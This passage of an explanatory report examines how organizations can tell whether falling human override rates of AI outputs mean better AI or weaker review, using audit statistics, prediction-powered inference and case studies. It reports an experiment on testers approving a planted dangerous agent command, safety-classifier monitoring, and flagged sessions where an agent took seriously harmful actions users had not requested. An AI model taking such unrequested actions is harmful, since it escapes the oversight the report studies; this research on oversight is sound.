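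These ranges are wide, but they are narrow enough to answer the insurer's question. The lowest plausible e is twice the 4% that would indicate better AI and nearly twice the 4.2% override rate, and the highest plausible h is about half the original 80%.

The best way to divide the checks depends on what the insurer most wants to know. The best split for estimating e alone would be about 47 overridden drafts and 663 approved ones. This would reduce the margin on e from 2.2 points to 1.9 but nearly triple the margin on f. A simple random sample of 710 drafts would estimate e about as well as the stratified sample, but it would include only about 30 overridden drafts, so it would estimate h and f less precisely.

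Drawing more cases than the audit needs also helps. The inspector general had to discard 70 of the 500 denials and payment refusals in its original sample, for reasons such as duplication. If the insurer draws a reserve list at random in advance and uses it in order, nobody can replace a difficult case with a convenient one.

### When missed errors are rare

An audit of this size gives a much less precise estimate if the AI has improved. In the insurer's better-AI scenario, staff approve 9,584 drafts, of which only 80 (0.8%) are wrong. A sample of 500 would contain about 4 errors on average, but could easily contain anywhere from 1 to 8. The true catch rate is 80%, but the insurer would estimate 94% (19 missed errors) if the sample contained 1 error, and 68% (153 missed errors) if it contained 8.

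Cronin and Vickers show the same problem in medical studies. If biopsies in their example had found 2 cancers among the people with normal scans, the scan's corrected detection rate would have been 77%, compared with 87% if they had found 1. They also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced that rate to 70%.

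If auditors find no errors in n randomly chosen cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. For 500 cases the limit is 0.6%, because at that rate a sample of 500 would have a 5% chance of containing no errors. Among the insurer's approved drafts, 0.6% would be about 58 missed errors.

Detecting a change is harder still. To compare error shares p₁ and p₂ in two periods, an organization needs roughly this many cases in each:

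n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The share of wrong drafts among approved ones rises from 2.2% to 7.0% between the start and the period of weaker review, and about 300 approved cases per period are enough to detect that. Detecting a rise from 0.8% to 1.6% requires about 2,900 per period. Missed errors double in this second comparison, but the difference is only 0.8 percentage points, and the number of cases needed increases as the square of the difference shrinks.

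### Oversampling, severity weights and pooling

If errors are concentrated in certain kinds of work, auditors can check more of that work. Suppose an insurer has approved 9,600 drafts, and 4% of the 1,600 for complex claims are wrong, compared with 0.16% of the 8,000 for simple claims. In total, about 77 drafts are wrong, or 0.8%. If the insurer checks 250 drafts of each kind and weights the results by each kind's share of the total, its estimate of the overall error rate is about as precise as one from 900 drafts drawn at random. Auditors would also find about 10 errors, instead of the 4 they would expect in 500 random drafts, which gives the insurer more examples to learn from.

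However, each simple draft in the sample now represents 32 others, so one unexpected error there raises the estimate by a third of a point. Leaving out the simple drafts would be worse, because any errors in them would go undetected. The inspector general suggested that Medicare's auditors target types of care with a history of wrong denials. That is a good way to find wrong denials, but a targeted sample alone can't show how common they are overall.

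Severity weights combine minor and serious errors in a single figure. The insurer could count each minor error as 1 and each serious error as 10. If the overall error rate fell from 10% to 6% while the serious error rate rose from 1% to 2%, the weighted total per 100 drafts would rise from 19 to 24. The weight of 10 is a judgment, so the insurer should choose it in advance and publish the unweighted rates too. The weighted total is also less certain than the unweighted rate because it depends heavily on a few serious errors.

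The insurer can also pool several periods. If it checks 500 approved drafts a quarter and finds no errors for a year, the upper limit on the error rate falls from 0.6% to 0.15% by the rule of three. But an average over a year can hide a sudden decline in the last quarter, and it means little if the insurer replaced the AI halfway through. At 500 checks a quarter, checking 2,900 drafts for each of two periods would take almost three years. Few AI systems stay the same for that long, so pooling is better for showing that errors have stayed rare than for detecting a change.

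### Prediction-powered inference

PPI++, which uses AI grades to adjust an error rate that people measured on a random sample, builds on an earlier method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the original version, in which λ, the factor that sets the grader's influence, is always 1. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea under the name "difference estimator". Its margin of error is:

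margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (grader's verdict − human verdict) / n + variance of grader's verdicts / N)

Here n is the number of outputs that humans checked and N is the number that only the grader checked. Because N is large, the second term is usually small, so the margin depends mainly on how much the grader and the auditors disagree. If they rarely disagree, a small human sample is enough.

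*PPI++* (2023) points out that a bad grader can make this margin wider than if the organization had ignored the grader, so the newer method lets λ vary. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed λ, the estimate remains unbiased even if the grader is biased. This depends on randomly choosing which cases people check.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human checks an organization still needs. Let n* be the number it would need without a grader, N the number of outputs the grader covers, including those that humans also check, and R² the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the humans'. Kim's formula can be rearranged as:

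human checks = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

In Kim's example, an evaluation would need 200 human checks without an AI grader, but only 65 with 2,000 AI grades and an R² of 0.7. Adding more AI grades helps less and less, because the number of human checks needed never falls below n* × (1 − R²), where n* is the number needed without a grader. Here, that minimum is 60.

By the formula, the insurer saves a smaller share of its human checks when errors are rare. Suppose a grader detects 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct drafts. If 10% of drafts are wrong, R² is about 0.62, and about 200 human checks plus 10,000 AI grades can replace 500 human checks. If 0.8% are wrong, R² falls to about 0.19, because three-quarters of the grader's flags are false. The grader then reduces the human checks needed per period only from 2,900 to about 2,500. With λ fixed at 1, it would make the margin about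 1.6 times as wide as the margin from human checks alone.

When errors are rare, using the grader to choose which drafts people check may be better. Among 9,600 approved drafts with 0.8% wrong, the grader would flag about 252, including 61 of the 77 errors. Auditors could check all the flagged drafts and 500 of the rest, without knowing which were which. If they found no errors among the 500, the estimated range for the overall share of wrong drafts would be about 0.6% to 1.2%, compared with typically about 0.3% to 1.6% from a random sample of the same size. But if they found even one error among the 500, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%, so the advantage isn't guaranteed.

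An organization can also assign more human checks to kinds of work where the grader is less reliable. Kim finds that this reduces the total number of human checks by up to 12.9% when reliability differs greatly between two kinds of work, but by only about 2% when the difference is moderate. The formula needs an estimate of R² from a pilot study, and if that estimate is too high, the organization will check too few cases.

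### What an audit costs and when it isn't worth it

Suppose that each human check takes two auditors half an hour each, at a total cost of $60, and that each AI grade costs 10 cents. The table shows what the insurer would pay to answer different questions:

| Question | Human checks | AI grades | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the share of wrong drafts among approved ones risen from 2.2% to 7.0%? | 600 over two periods | None | $36,000 |
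| What are e, h and f this quarter, if about 10% of drafts are wrong? | 710 | None | $42,600 |
| What is e to within 2.6 points, if about 10% of drafts are wrong? | 500 | None | $30,000 |
| The same, with prediction-powered inference | 200 | 10,000 | $13,000 |
| Has the share of wrong drafts among approved ones risen from 0.8% to 1.6%? | 5,800 over two periods | None | $348,000 |
| The same, with prediction-powered inference | 5,000 over two periods | 19,200 | About $302,000 |

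If staff spend six minutes on each draft, their original review of 10,000 drafts takes 1,000 hours. Auditing 2,900 of those drafts would take 2,900 hours, nearly three times as long. The audit could still be worthwhile if the errors are serious. A rise from 0.8% to 1.6% means about 77 more missed errors a quarter. If each costs $200 to fix, they cost about $15,000 a quarter, and the comparison would take almost six years to pay for itself even if it led the insurer to prevent all of them. If each costs $10,000, it would pay for itself within a quarter.

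Cheaper staff can audit some of the cases. For the 2022 report, the inspector general's coding experts settled 268 of 430 cases by themselves, and physicians reviewed only the 162 that raised a medical question. The insurer could have junior auditors handle cases that depend only on dates or policy limits, and save its specialists for the rest.

Some organizations have too few cases to make the comparison. A clinic whose staff approve 300 AI outputs a month would need almost ten months to reach 2,900, and another ten for the second period. It can still check a few hundred at random to estimate an upper limit on missed errors, follow up outcomes where they are quick and clear, or plant known errors to estimate the catch rate. If its override rate then falls from 3% to 2%, the clinic should say it doesn't know why.

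## Comparing the two trends: earned trust or weaker review

An organization that has counted overrides consistently and measured the AI error rate on the same outputs can subtract one from the other. The result, e − O, is the gap. Because the override rate O consists of the errors that reviewers caught, e·h, and the correct outputs that they overrode anyway, (1 − e)·f, the subtraction leaves:

e − O = e(1 − h) − (1 − e)·f

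So the gap equals missed errors minus mistaken overrides, each as a share of all outputs.

The insurer's staff initially miss errors in 2.0% of drafts and mistakenly override 1.8%, a gap of 0.2 percentage points. If the AI improves, the gap stays near zero, at −0.2 points. If review weakens, it grows to 5.8 points, because staff miss errors in 6.7% of drafts and mistakenly override only 0.9%. The override rate is 4.2% in both cases.

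Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance in an equivalent way. They compare the share of AI recommendations that people follow with the share that are right, and the difference between the two is the gap. People over-rely on the AI if they follow more recommendations than are right, and under-rely on it if they follow fewer.

A large positive gap is strong evidence of a problem, because the rate of missed errors must be at least as large as the gap. A large negative gap is also informative, at least for yes-or-no decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if people override more than twice as often as the AI is wrong, the final decisions must be less accurate than the AI's own. For example, if the AI is wrong on 4% of outputs and reviewers override 9%, they correct at most 4% and introduce new errors in at least 5%.

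### How the gap can mislead

The gap can widen without harm. Suppose the insurer's AI is still wrong 10% of the time and staff still catch 80% of its errors, but they stop overriding correct drafts. The override rate falls from 9.8% to 8.0% and the gap grows from 0.2 to 2.0 points, but missed errors stay at 2.0% of drafts.

The gap can also be zero while review is failing. If the AI is wrong on 10% of drafts, and staff catch half of those errors but also override 5.6% of correct drafts, the override rate is about 10%, almost the same as the error rate. Yet staff approve errors in 5.0% of drafts, two and a half times the share at the start.

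Something like this happened in an experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyzed. The AI was wrong in 42.9% of cases and people overrode it in 40.4%, a gap of 2.5 points. But people missed half of the AI's errors, and nearly half of their overrides were mistaken. In another version of the experiment, explanations that highlighted gendered features led people to override the AI more often. The gap moved closer to zero, at −0.6 points, while the accuracy of final decisions fell from 59.5% to 58.0%. That drop may be due to chance, but a manager aiming for a gap of zero would have counted the change as an improvement.

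The gap fails in these cases because it is a difference, so missed errors and mistaken overrides can rise together without changing it. An organization should therefore report the catch rate and missed errors alongside the gap, since the same audit provides all three.

### A near-zero gap in a Seoul emergency department

Hospital drug alerts show that a small gap between override and error rates can be misleading. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department. The alerts came from fixed rules rather than a modern AI model. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and judged whether each alert was relevant and whether the prescribing physician had responded well. An irrelevant alert corresponds to a wrong AI output.

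| | Irrelevant alerts | Relevant alerts | All alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overridden | 340 | 15 | 355 |
| Not overridden | 14 | 13 | 27 |
| Total | 354 | 28 | 382 |

The system was wrong 92.7% of the time, and physicians overrode it 92.9% of the time. The two rates differ by only one alert because physicians accepted 14 irrelevant alerts and overrode 15 relevant ones. The catch rate was excellent, at 96%. The weakness here was the mistaken-override rate, since those 15 alerts were 54% of all the relevant ones. In a warning system, mistaken overrides can be the more dangerous error because they let risky prescriptions through.

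But the physicians did better than chance. Someone who overrode 355 of the 382 alerts at random would have overridden about 26 of the 28 relevant ones.

Whether physicians appear to have any skill at recognizing relevant alerts depends on how one counts overrides. The hospital's log recorded 200 alerts as overridden, of which 7.0% were relevant, and 182 as accepted, of which 7.7% were relevant. By that count, physicians seem to have ignored relevance. But many physicians had deleted a prescription after an alert and then ordered it again. Park and colleagues counted a repeat prescription within 48 hours as an override, which moved at least 155 alerts out of the accepted group. After that change, 4% of the overridden alerts and 48% of the accepted ones were relevant.

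Park and colleagues chose 20 alert types that physicians often overrode, then took up to ten overridden and ten accepted alerts of each type and didn't weight the results, so these figures don't describe the whole hospital. The raters who set the standard agreed only moderately on whether an alert was relevant (kappa 0.47) and less on whether the physician's response was appropriate (0.28). The definition of a relevant alert included having helped the physician, so the raters' verdicts weren't fully independent of what the physician did. With only 28 relevant alerts, a few different judgments would noticeably change the share that physicians overrode. Given these problems, a gap of one alert is too small to mean anything.

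### Patterns and what to check next

The table below shows seven ways the insurer's figures could change. Each starts from an AI error rate of 10%, an override rate of 9.8%, a catch rate of 80% and missed errors of 2.0%.

| e | O | h | Missed errors | Likely reading | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 4.2% | 80% | 0.8% | The AI has improved and review has held up | Did the cases get easier? If not, does full review still pay? |
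| 10% | 4.2% | 33% | 6.7% | Review has weakened | Workload, time per case and pressure not to override |
| 5% | 4.2% | 64% | 1.8% | The AI has improved and review has weakened | Do staff still catch the same planted errors as before? |
| 10% | 8.0% | 80% | 2.0% | Staff make fewer mistaken overrides | Has the catch rate held up for subtle errors? |
| 10% | 10.0% | 50% | 5.0% | Staff override as often but choose the wrong drafts | Override targets, unclear criteria or missing expertise |
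| 16% | 9.7% | 50% | 8.0% | The AI has got worse and staff haven't noticed | Recent updates and new kinds of claims |
| 16% | 14.5% | 80% | 3.2% | The AI has got worse and staff are responding | Should the insurer go back to the previous version? |

An AI that gets worse while overrides stay near 10% is probably the easiest problem to overlook, because nothing in the override log changes.

In the mixed case, with an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 64%, missed errors fall only from 200 to 180 per 10,000 drafts. The better AI alone would have cut them to 100, but the lower catch rate added 80 back, so the insurer lost four-fifths of the possible reduction. The gap rises only from 0.2 to about 0.9 points, too little for an audit of a few hundred drafts to detect.

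The catch rate can fall without staff becoming careless, because the mix of errors may change. Suppose 6% of drafts contain an obvious error, which staff catch 95% of the time, and 4% contain a subtle one, which they catch 57.5% of the time. The overall catch rate is 80%. An update then removes all the obvious errors. Staff read as carefully as before, but their catch rate is now 57.5%. Missed errors fall only from 2.0% to 1.7% of drafts, even though the AI makes 60% fewer errors.

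Planting the same kinds of errors in both periods helps distinguish these explanations. If reviewers catch as many planted errors as before, the AI's remaining errors have probably become harder to spot. If they catch fewer, something about the reviewers or their working conditions has changed.

Measures of reviewers' activity or confidence are a poor substitute for the catch rate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected results, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, though they found the defects much more often on some tasks than on others. A manager who tracked the time spent on each case, or asked reviewers how sure they felt, could easily conclude that review was working.

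### People miss more errors when errors are rare

The catch rate (h) may also fall because the AI error rate (e) has fallen. People tend to miss things they rarely see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time.

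Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of all the cases the radiologists saw in that period had cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic. The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference between the settings. But Evans and colleagues reasonably point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

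*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably. In an audit of AI review, the same shift would lower both the catch rate and the mistaken-override rate. The true effect is probably smaller than the paper's average, because smaller studies reported larger effects and the researchers couldn't get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

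Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each case whether they had been right, probably because the feedback almost always confirmed that there was nothing to find. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to count milder examples as the rare thing they were looking for. Reviewers of AI output might likewise start to override trivial faults once serious ones become rare. Their override rate would then fall more slowly than the AI error rate.

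Research on automation also gives mixed results. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more failures when a system was less reliable, though they noticed even more when they did the task by hand. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that reliability had no overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. People rejected the more reliable system's wrong advice less often only when the system showed more about how it had reached its advice.

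The rarity of errors alone probably can't cancel the benefit of better AI. If the error rate falls from 10% to 4%, the insurer's catch rate would have to fall from 80% to 50% before missed errors returned to 2.0% of decisions. In the laboratory experiment, reducing the frequency of targets from 10% to 1% almost doubled the share that people missed, but missed targets still fell from 1.6% to 0.3% of all images. Rarity also can't explain a fall in the catch rate if the error rate is still 10%. Most of this research involves searching images, so the numbers may not carry over to reading claims decisions.

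Adding reviewers can mean that more errors are missed if the reviewers decide by majority. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and majority votes missed even more. For the insurer with a catch rate of 33%, a majority vote among three independent reviewers would lower it to about 25%. If one objection were enough to override a draft, the catch rate would rise to 70%, but reviewers would mistakenly override about 3% of correct drafts instead of 1%.

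Planted errors can improve detection as well as measure it. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues gave people feedback on practice images. When the share of cancerous cells in those images was raised from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work, where the share stayed at 20%. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare letter and found that adding known targets throughout the task helped them find the real ones. The benefit depended on how often the planted letter matched the one they were looking for. Planted arithmetic mistakes may therefore do little to help the insurer's staff notice a misread policy. Planting many errors also makes errors more common, so the catch rate during a test may be higher than in ordinary work.

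### When less checking is justified

Reviewers can be right to spend less time on each case. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who divide limited time between doing each project well and finishing more projects. If they judge the AI accurately, they are right to put less effort into each project as the AI improves, and total performance rises. If they overrate the AI, they cut back too far, and a better AI can lower total performance. If they underrate it, performance still improves, but more slowly. An organization that measures e can tell its reviewers the result, which should help most when they overrate the AI.

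According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of complacency generally require that people monitor a system less than some standard says they should. A simple cost calculation can supply that standard. Suppose the insurer pays $5 to review a draft and loses $200 on each missed error. Review pays for itself if:

e × h × $200 > $5

With a catch rate of 80%, the break-even error rate is 5 / (0.8 × 200), or about 3.1%. At 4%, review is still narrowly worth its cost.

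| | Loss prevented per draft | Loss from missed errors per draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start (e = 10%, h = 80%) | $16.00 | $4.00 |
| Better AI (e = 4%, h = 80%) | $6.40 | $1.60 |
| Weaker review (e = 10%, h = 33%) | $6.60 | $13.40 |
| Mixed case (e = 5%, h = 64%) | $6.40 | $3.60 |

Review prevents about the same loss in the last three cases, but the insurer should respond to them differently. If the AI has improved, even perfect reviewers would save only another $1.60 per draft, so there is little reason to spend more on review. If review has weakened, restoring the catch rate to 80% would save $9.40 per draft, so the insurer could afford to spend a lot on restoring it.

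A low catch rate can also make review look useless when it only needs improvement. At a catch rate of 33%, the break-even error rate rises to 7.6%. If the AI were wrong 6% of the time, the current review would cost more than it saved, while competent review would save nearly twice its cost. The insurer should therefore do the calculation with both its current catch rate and the one it could realistically achieve.

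Mistaken overrides raise the break-even error rate slightly. If staff override 1% of correct drafts and each of these mistakes costs $50, the rate rises from 3.1% to about 3.4%.

An average error rate can combine types of work that should be treated very differently. Suppose the better AI gets 1% of 8,000 simple claims wrong and 16% of 2,000 complex ones, for an overall rate of 4%. Reviewing everything costs $50,000 and prevents $64,000 of losses. Reviewing only the complex claims costs $10,000 and prevents $51,200. The net benefit rises from $14,000 to $41,200, but missed errors also rise, from 80 to 144, and someone has to decide whether customers would find that acceptable. The insurer would still need to audit some of the simple claims.

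Ghanem argues that an AI system should have more freedom when people can undo its actions, when there is an independent check of known reliability, when a decision can't wait for competent review, or when there are so many decisions that review would become rubber-stamping. Ghanem recommends letting the system take more kinds of action by itself, within limits agreed in advance, and auditing a sample afterwards, rather than having people approve every action with less and less care.

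Ghanem also predicts that when volume is high, auditing a sample will catch more errors than requiring approval for every action, but offers this as a hypothesis to test. Even perfect auditors who check 10% of outputs will directly catch only about 10% of errors, while the insurer's weakened reviewers still catch 33%. At that sampling rate, auditing does better only if the people approving every action miss more than about 90% of errors, or if someone uses the errors in the sample to fix the AI or tighten its limits.

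### The cost of keeping reviewers attentive

The break-even calculation assumes that careful review always costs $5. But it may cost more as the AI improves, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon at the Wharton School. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that careful reviewers of a reliable AI spend nearly all their effort on work that turns out to be correct. They gain little by looking closely, so an employer has to pay them more and more to do it. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

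In a simplified payment scheme, careful reading takes a reviewer effort worth $2 per draft, and the insurer pays a bonus for every correct final decision. Careful reading makes a decision correct only if the AI was wrong and the reviewer notices, which has a probability of e × h, the AI's error rate times the reviewer's catch rate. To make careful reading worthwhile, the bonus must be at least $2 / (e × h). With a catch rate of 80%, that is $25 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $62.50 at 4% and $250 at 1%, which is more than the $200 loss the bonus was meant to prevent. The insurer would also pay the bonus on almost every draft, mostly for work the AI got right without help.

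Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct final outputs, the expected payment needed to maintain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/e. More complicated schemes can slow this growth, but the payment still increases without limit as e approaches zero if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final outputs.

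A firm facing these costs might rationally delay adopting better AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Wharton also suggests choosing AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know which work to check. The economist Alex Moehring, in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, suggests automating decisions where the AI is highly confident and giving people the harder cases. That works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which the organization can check by auditing some of the automated decisions.

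To get around the paradox, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small, random share of the AI's outputs and paying a bonus to anyone who corrects one. If the insurer plants errors in 2% of drafts, a bonus of $125 for each one caught is worth $2 per draft on average to a careful reviewer who catches 80% of them. The size of the bonus depends on how many errors the insurer plants, not on how many the AI makes, so it stays the same as the AI improves. Staff must be unable to tell planted errors from real ones, and the insurer has to remove any planted errors they miss before the letter reaches a customer.

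These results come from models in which people weigh effort against money and know how often the AI is wrong. Real reviewers may also care about customers or their professional reputation. Wharton argues that such norms aren't enough to keep reviewers attentive when an AI rarely fails, but an organization can test this by tracking the catch rate as e falls. Reviewers can also trust a good AI too little. Moehring and colleagues found that the hundreds of radiologists they studied underweighted the AI's predictions relative to their own judgment. On average, the radiologists did no better with the AI than without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them.

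### Severe errors and lost skill

Even a reliable AI may be worth reviewing, because a few disasters can greatly raise the average cost of an error and so lower the break-even error rate. Suppose the insurer's AI is wrong 1% of the time. If every missed error costs $200, a $5 review prevents only $1.60 of losses on average. If one error in 100 costs $50,000 instead, the average cost of an error is $698, and the same review prevents about $5.58.

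Such an estimate could easily be wrong. Only one draft in 10,000 would contain a severe error, so an audit of a few hundred would almost certainly find none, and the insurer would have to judge the risk from other evidence. The estimate also assumes that staff catch 80% of severe errors, but they may catch fewer if those errors are unusual. Checking only for the costliest mistakes, such as wrongly refusing a very large claim, could make more sense than a general review.

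*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them and may gradually lose the ability to notice what a contract leaves out.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) turns this concern into a formula. In its model, people gain skill when they work through a case that the AI got wrong, and lose skill when they leave a case to the AI. To keep their skill from declining, they must work actively on at least this share of cases:

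minimum share = γ / (φ × e + γ)

If the skill gained from each AI failure (φ) is ten times the skill lost with each case left to the AI (γ), people must work actively on 50% of cases to keep their skill from declining when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. That share rises to 71% when the AI is wrong 4% of the time and 91% when it is wrong 1% of the time. For radiology, where the AI is very good, *The Institutional Window* puts the share above 90%.

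These figures assume that people learn nothing from cases the AI got right. If people learned a tenth as much from each of those cases as from a failure, the required shares would be only 34%, 42% and 48%. The share still rises as the AI improves, but far more slowly. An organization is unlikely to know how much its staff learn from either kind of case.

The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. If the insurer's staff decided 3% of claims from scratch at $40 each, practice would add $1.20 to the average cost of a draft. Some of these claims could also serve as blind re-reviews, since staff would decide them without seeing the AI's draft, if the insurer chose them at random and followed the rest of the re-review procedure.

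## What was found where both were measured

Anthropic has published figures on both interventions and success for its own staff, but only for two dates. It reports that between August and December 2025, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 and the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. People appear to have stepped in less because the agent needed less help.

### A success rate that Claude judged

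Claude sorted each session into one of four difficulty levels and judged whether the task had succeeded. If Claude's mistakes became harder for it to notice, the measured success rate would rise even if the work were no better.

The intervention count is an average over all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks. An engineer who corrects Claude three times and ends up with working code has presumably had a successful session, so the success rate reflects what Claude and the engineer achieved together and can't be converted into an AI error rate (e). How much the doubling reduced failures also depends on the starting rate. A rise from 10% to 20% would cut failures from 90% to 80%, whereas a rise from 45% to 90% would cut them from 55% to 10%.

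Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), uses a somewhat better standard. It covers about 400,000 sessions and measures success by verifiable evidence, such as passing tests or committed work (code saved to the project's history). Tests can be an independent standard, but a commit isn't, because a user who has stopped reading the code will commit bad work as readily as good.

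Better work by Claude probably explains part of the fall in interventions. But the figures don't count the errors staff approved in August or December, so staff may also have become less careful.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic measured the catch rate (h) directly in an experiment published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

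143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Every tester faced one dangerous command, so the decline can't be explained by fewer AI errors.

Such a decline would barely change the override rate. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users reject 3% of all commands, or 30,000 in a million. If the share of dangerous commands they reject falls from 17% to 5%, they block 50 dangerous commands instead of 170. Total rejections drop to 29,880, which is still 3.0% of all commands.

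Anthropic also ran the same commands past auto mode, its automated classifier. Anthropic gives enough counts to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the commands by itself. Adding the testers' judgment would have raised that to 89.6%, so human review added almost nothing to the classifier on these commands.

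Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in the experiment. Without this mistaken-override rate (f), it's hard to know how well the testers distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. Ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts, which isn't far below the 5% of dangerous commands that testers blocked late in a session, although the two groups may not be comparable.

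The size of the decline is uncertain too. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw the command that late or whether it chose the timing at random. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. The decline also took place within a single session, so it could be fatigue that sleep would cure, or it could build up over months, as the insurer fears.

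Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with auto mode, so it had an interest in the result. It also reports weaker evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

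### Call screeners who could check the score for themselves

Reviewers can do much better when they have other information to compare with the AI's output. In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 for calls to its child-welfare hotline. The score reflects the chance that a child will later enter care outside the home or be the subject of another call. Screeners decide which calls to investigate. If the predicted risk of care outside the home is 18 or more, the system labels an investigation mandatory, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

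A fault then caused the system to miscalculate some scores, mainly by reading zeros where the county's records held other values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. The fault worked much like a set of planted errors, except that it was accidental and the screeners were making real decisions.

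Screeners investigated 66% of the calls that the system labeled mandatory, so they overrode 34%. Among calls that shouldn't have had the label, they overrode 43%, so they must have overridden fewer than 34% of the correctly labeled calls. They could tell wrong labels from right ones to some extent, but they still followed more than half of the wrong ones.

The screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate calls that should have had the mandatory label, whatever score the system displayed. They also seem to have been right to investigate the underestimated calls. In the 11-to-15 range, more than half of those investigations led the county to offer services, compared with 15% of the investigations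 into other calls.

These results depend on treating the recalculated score as correct, but that score doesn't show what happened to the child. Some recalculated scores used information that had changed since the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. The errors were also often mild, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, so a screener who followed a slightly wrong score may still have made a good decision. Investigation results exist only for calls that screeners chose to investigate.

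Still, the study is good evidence that people don't always defer to a machine. But its screeners had the caller's account and could look up family records that the system had misread. Many reviewers of AI output, such as an insurance reviewer who sees only the AI's summary of a claim, have no comparable information.

However, people who have other information don't always catch the AI's errors. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about patients after seeing their vital signs and lab results. Accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate predictions worsened it by more than 100%, even when annotated data on the screen didn't support them. Most participants were undergraduates, and the prediction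 appeared as a solid red bar that was hard to ignore, so inexperience and design may explain much of the contrast with Allegheny County.

### Bail judges whose overrides made things worse

Most overrides can be harmful even when a high override rate looks like healthy independence. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and over half of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

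The researchers judged the overrides by misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could get around the selective labels problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones.

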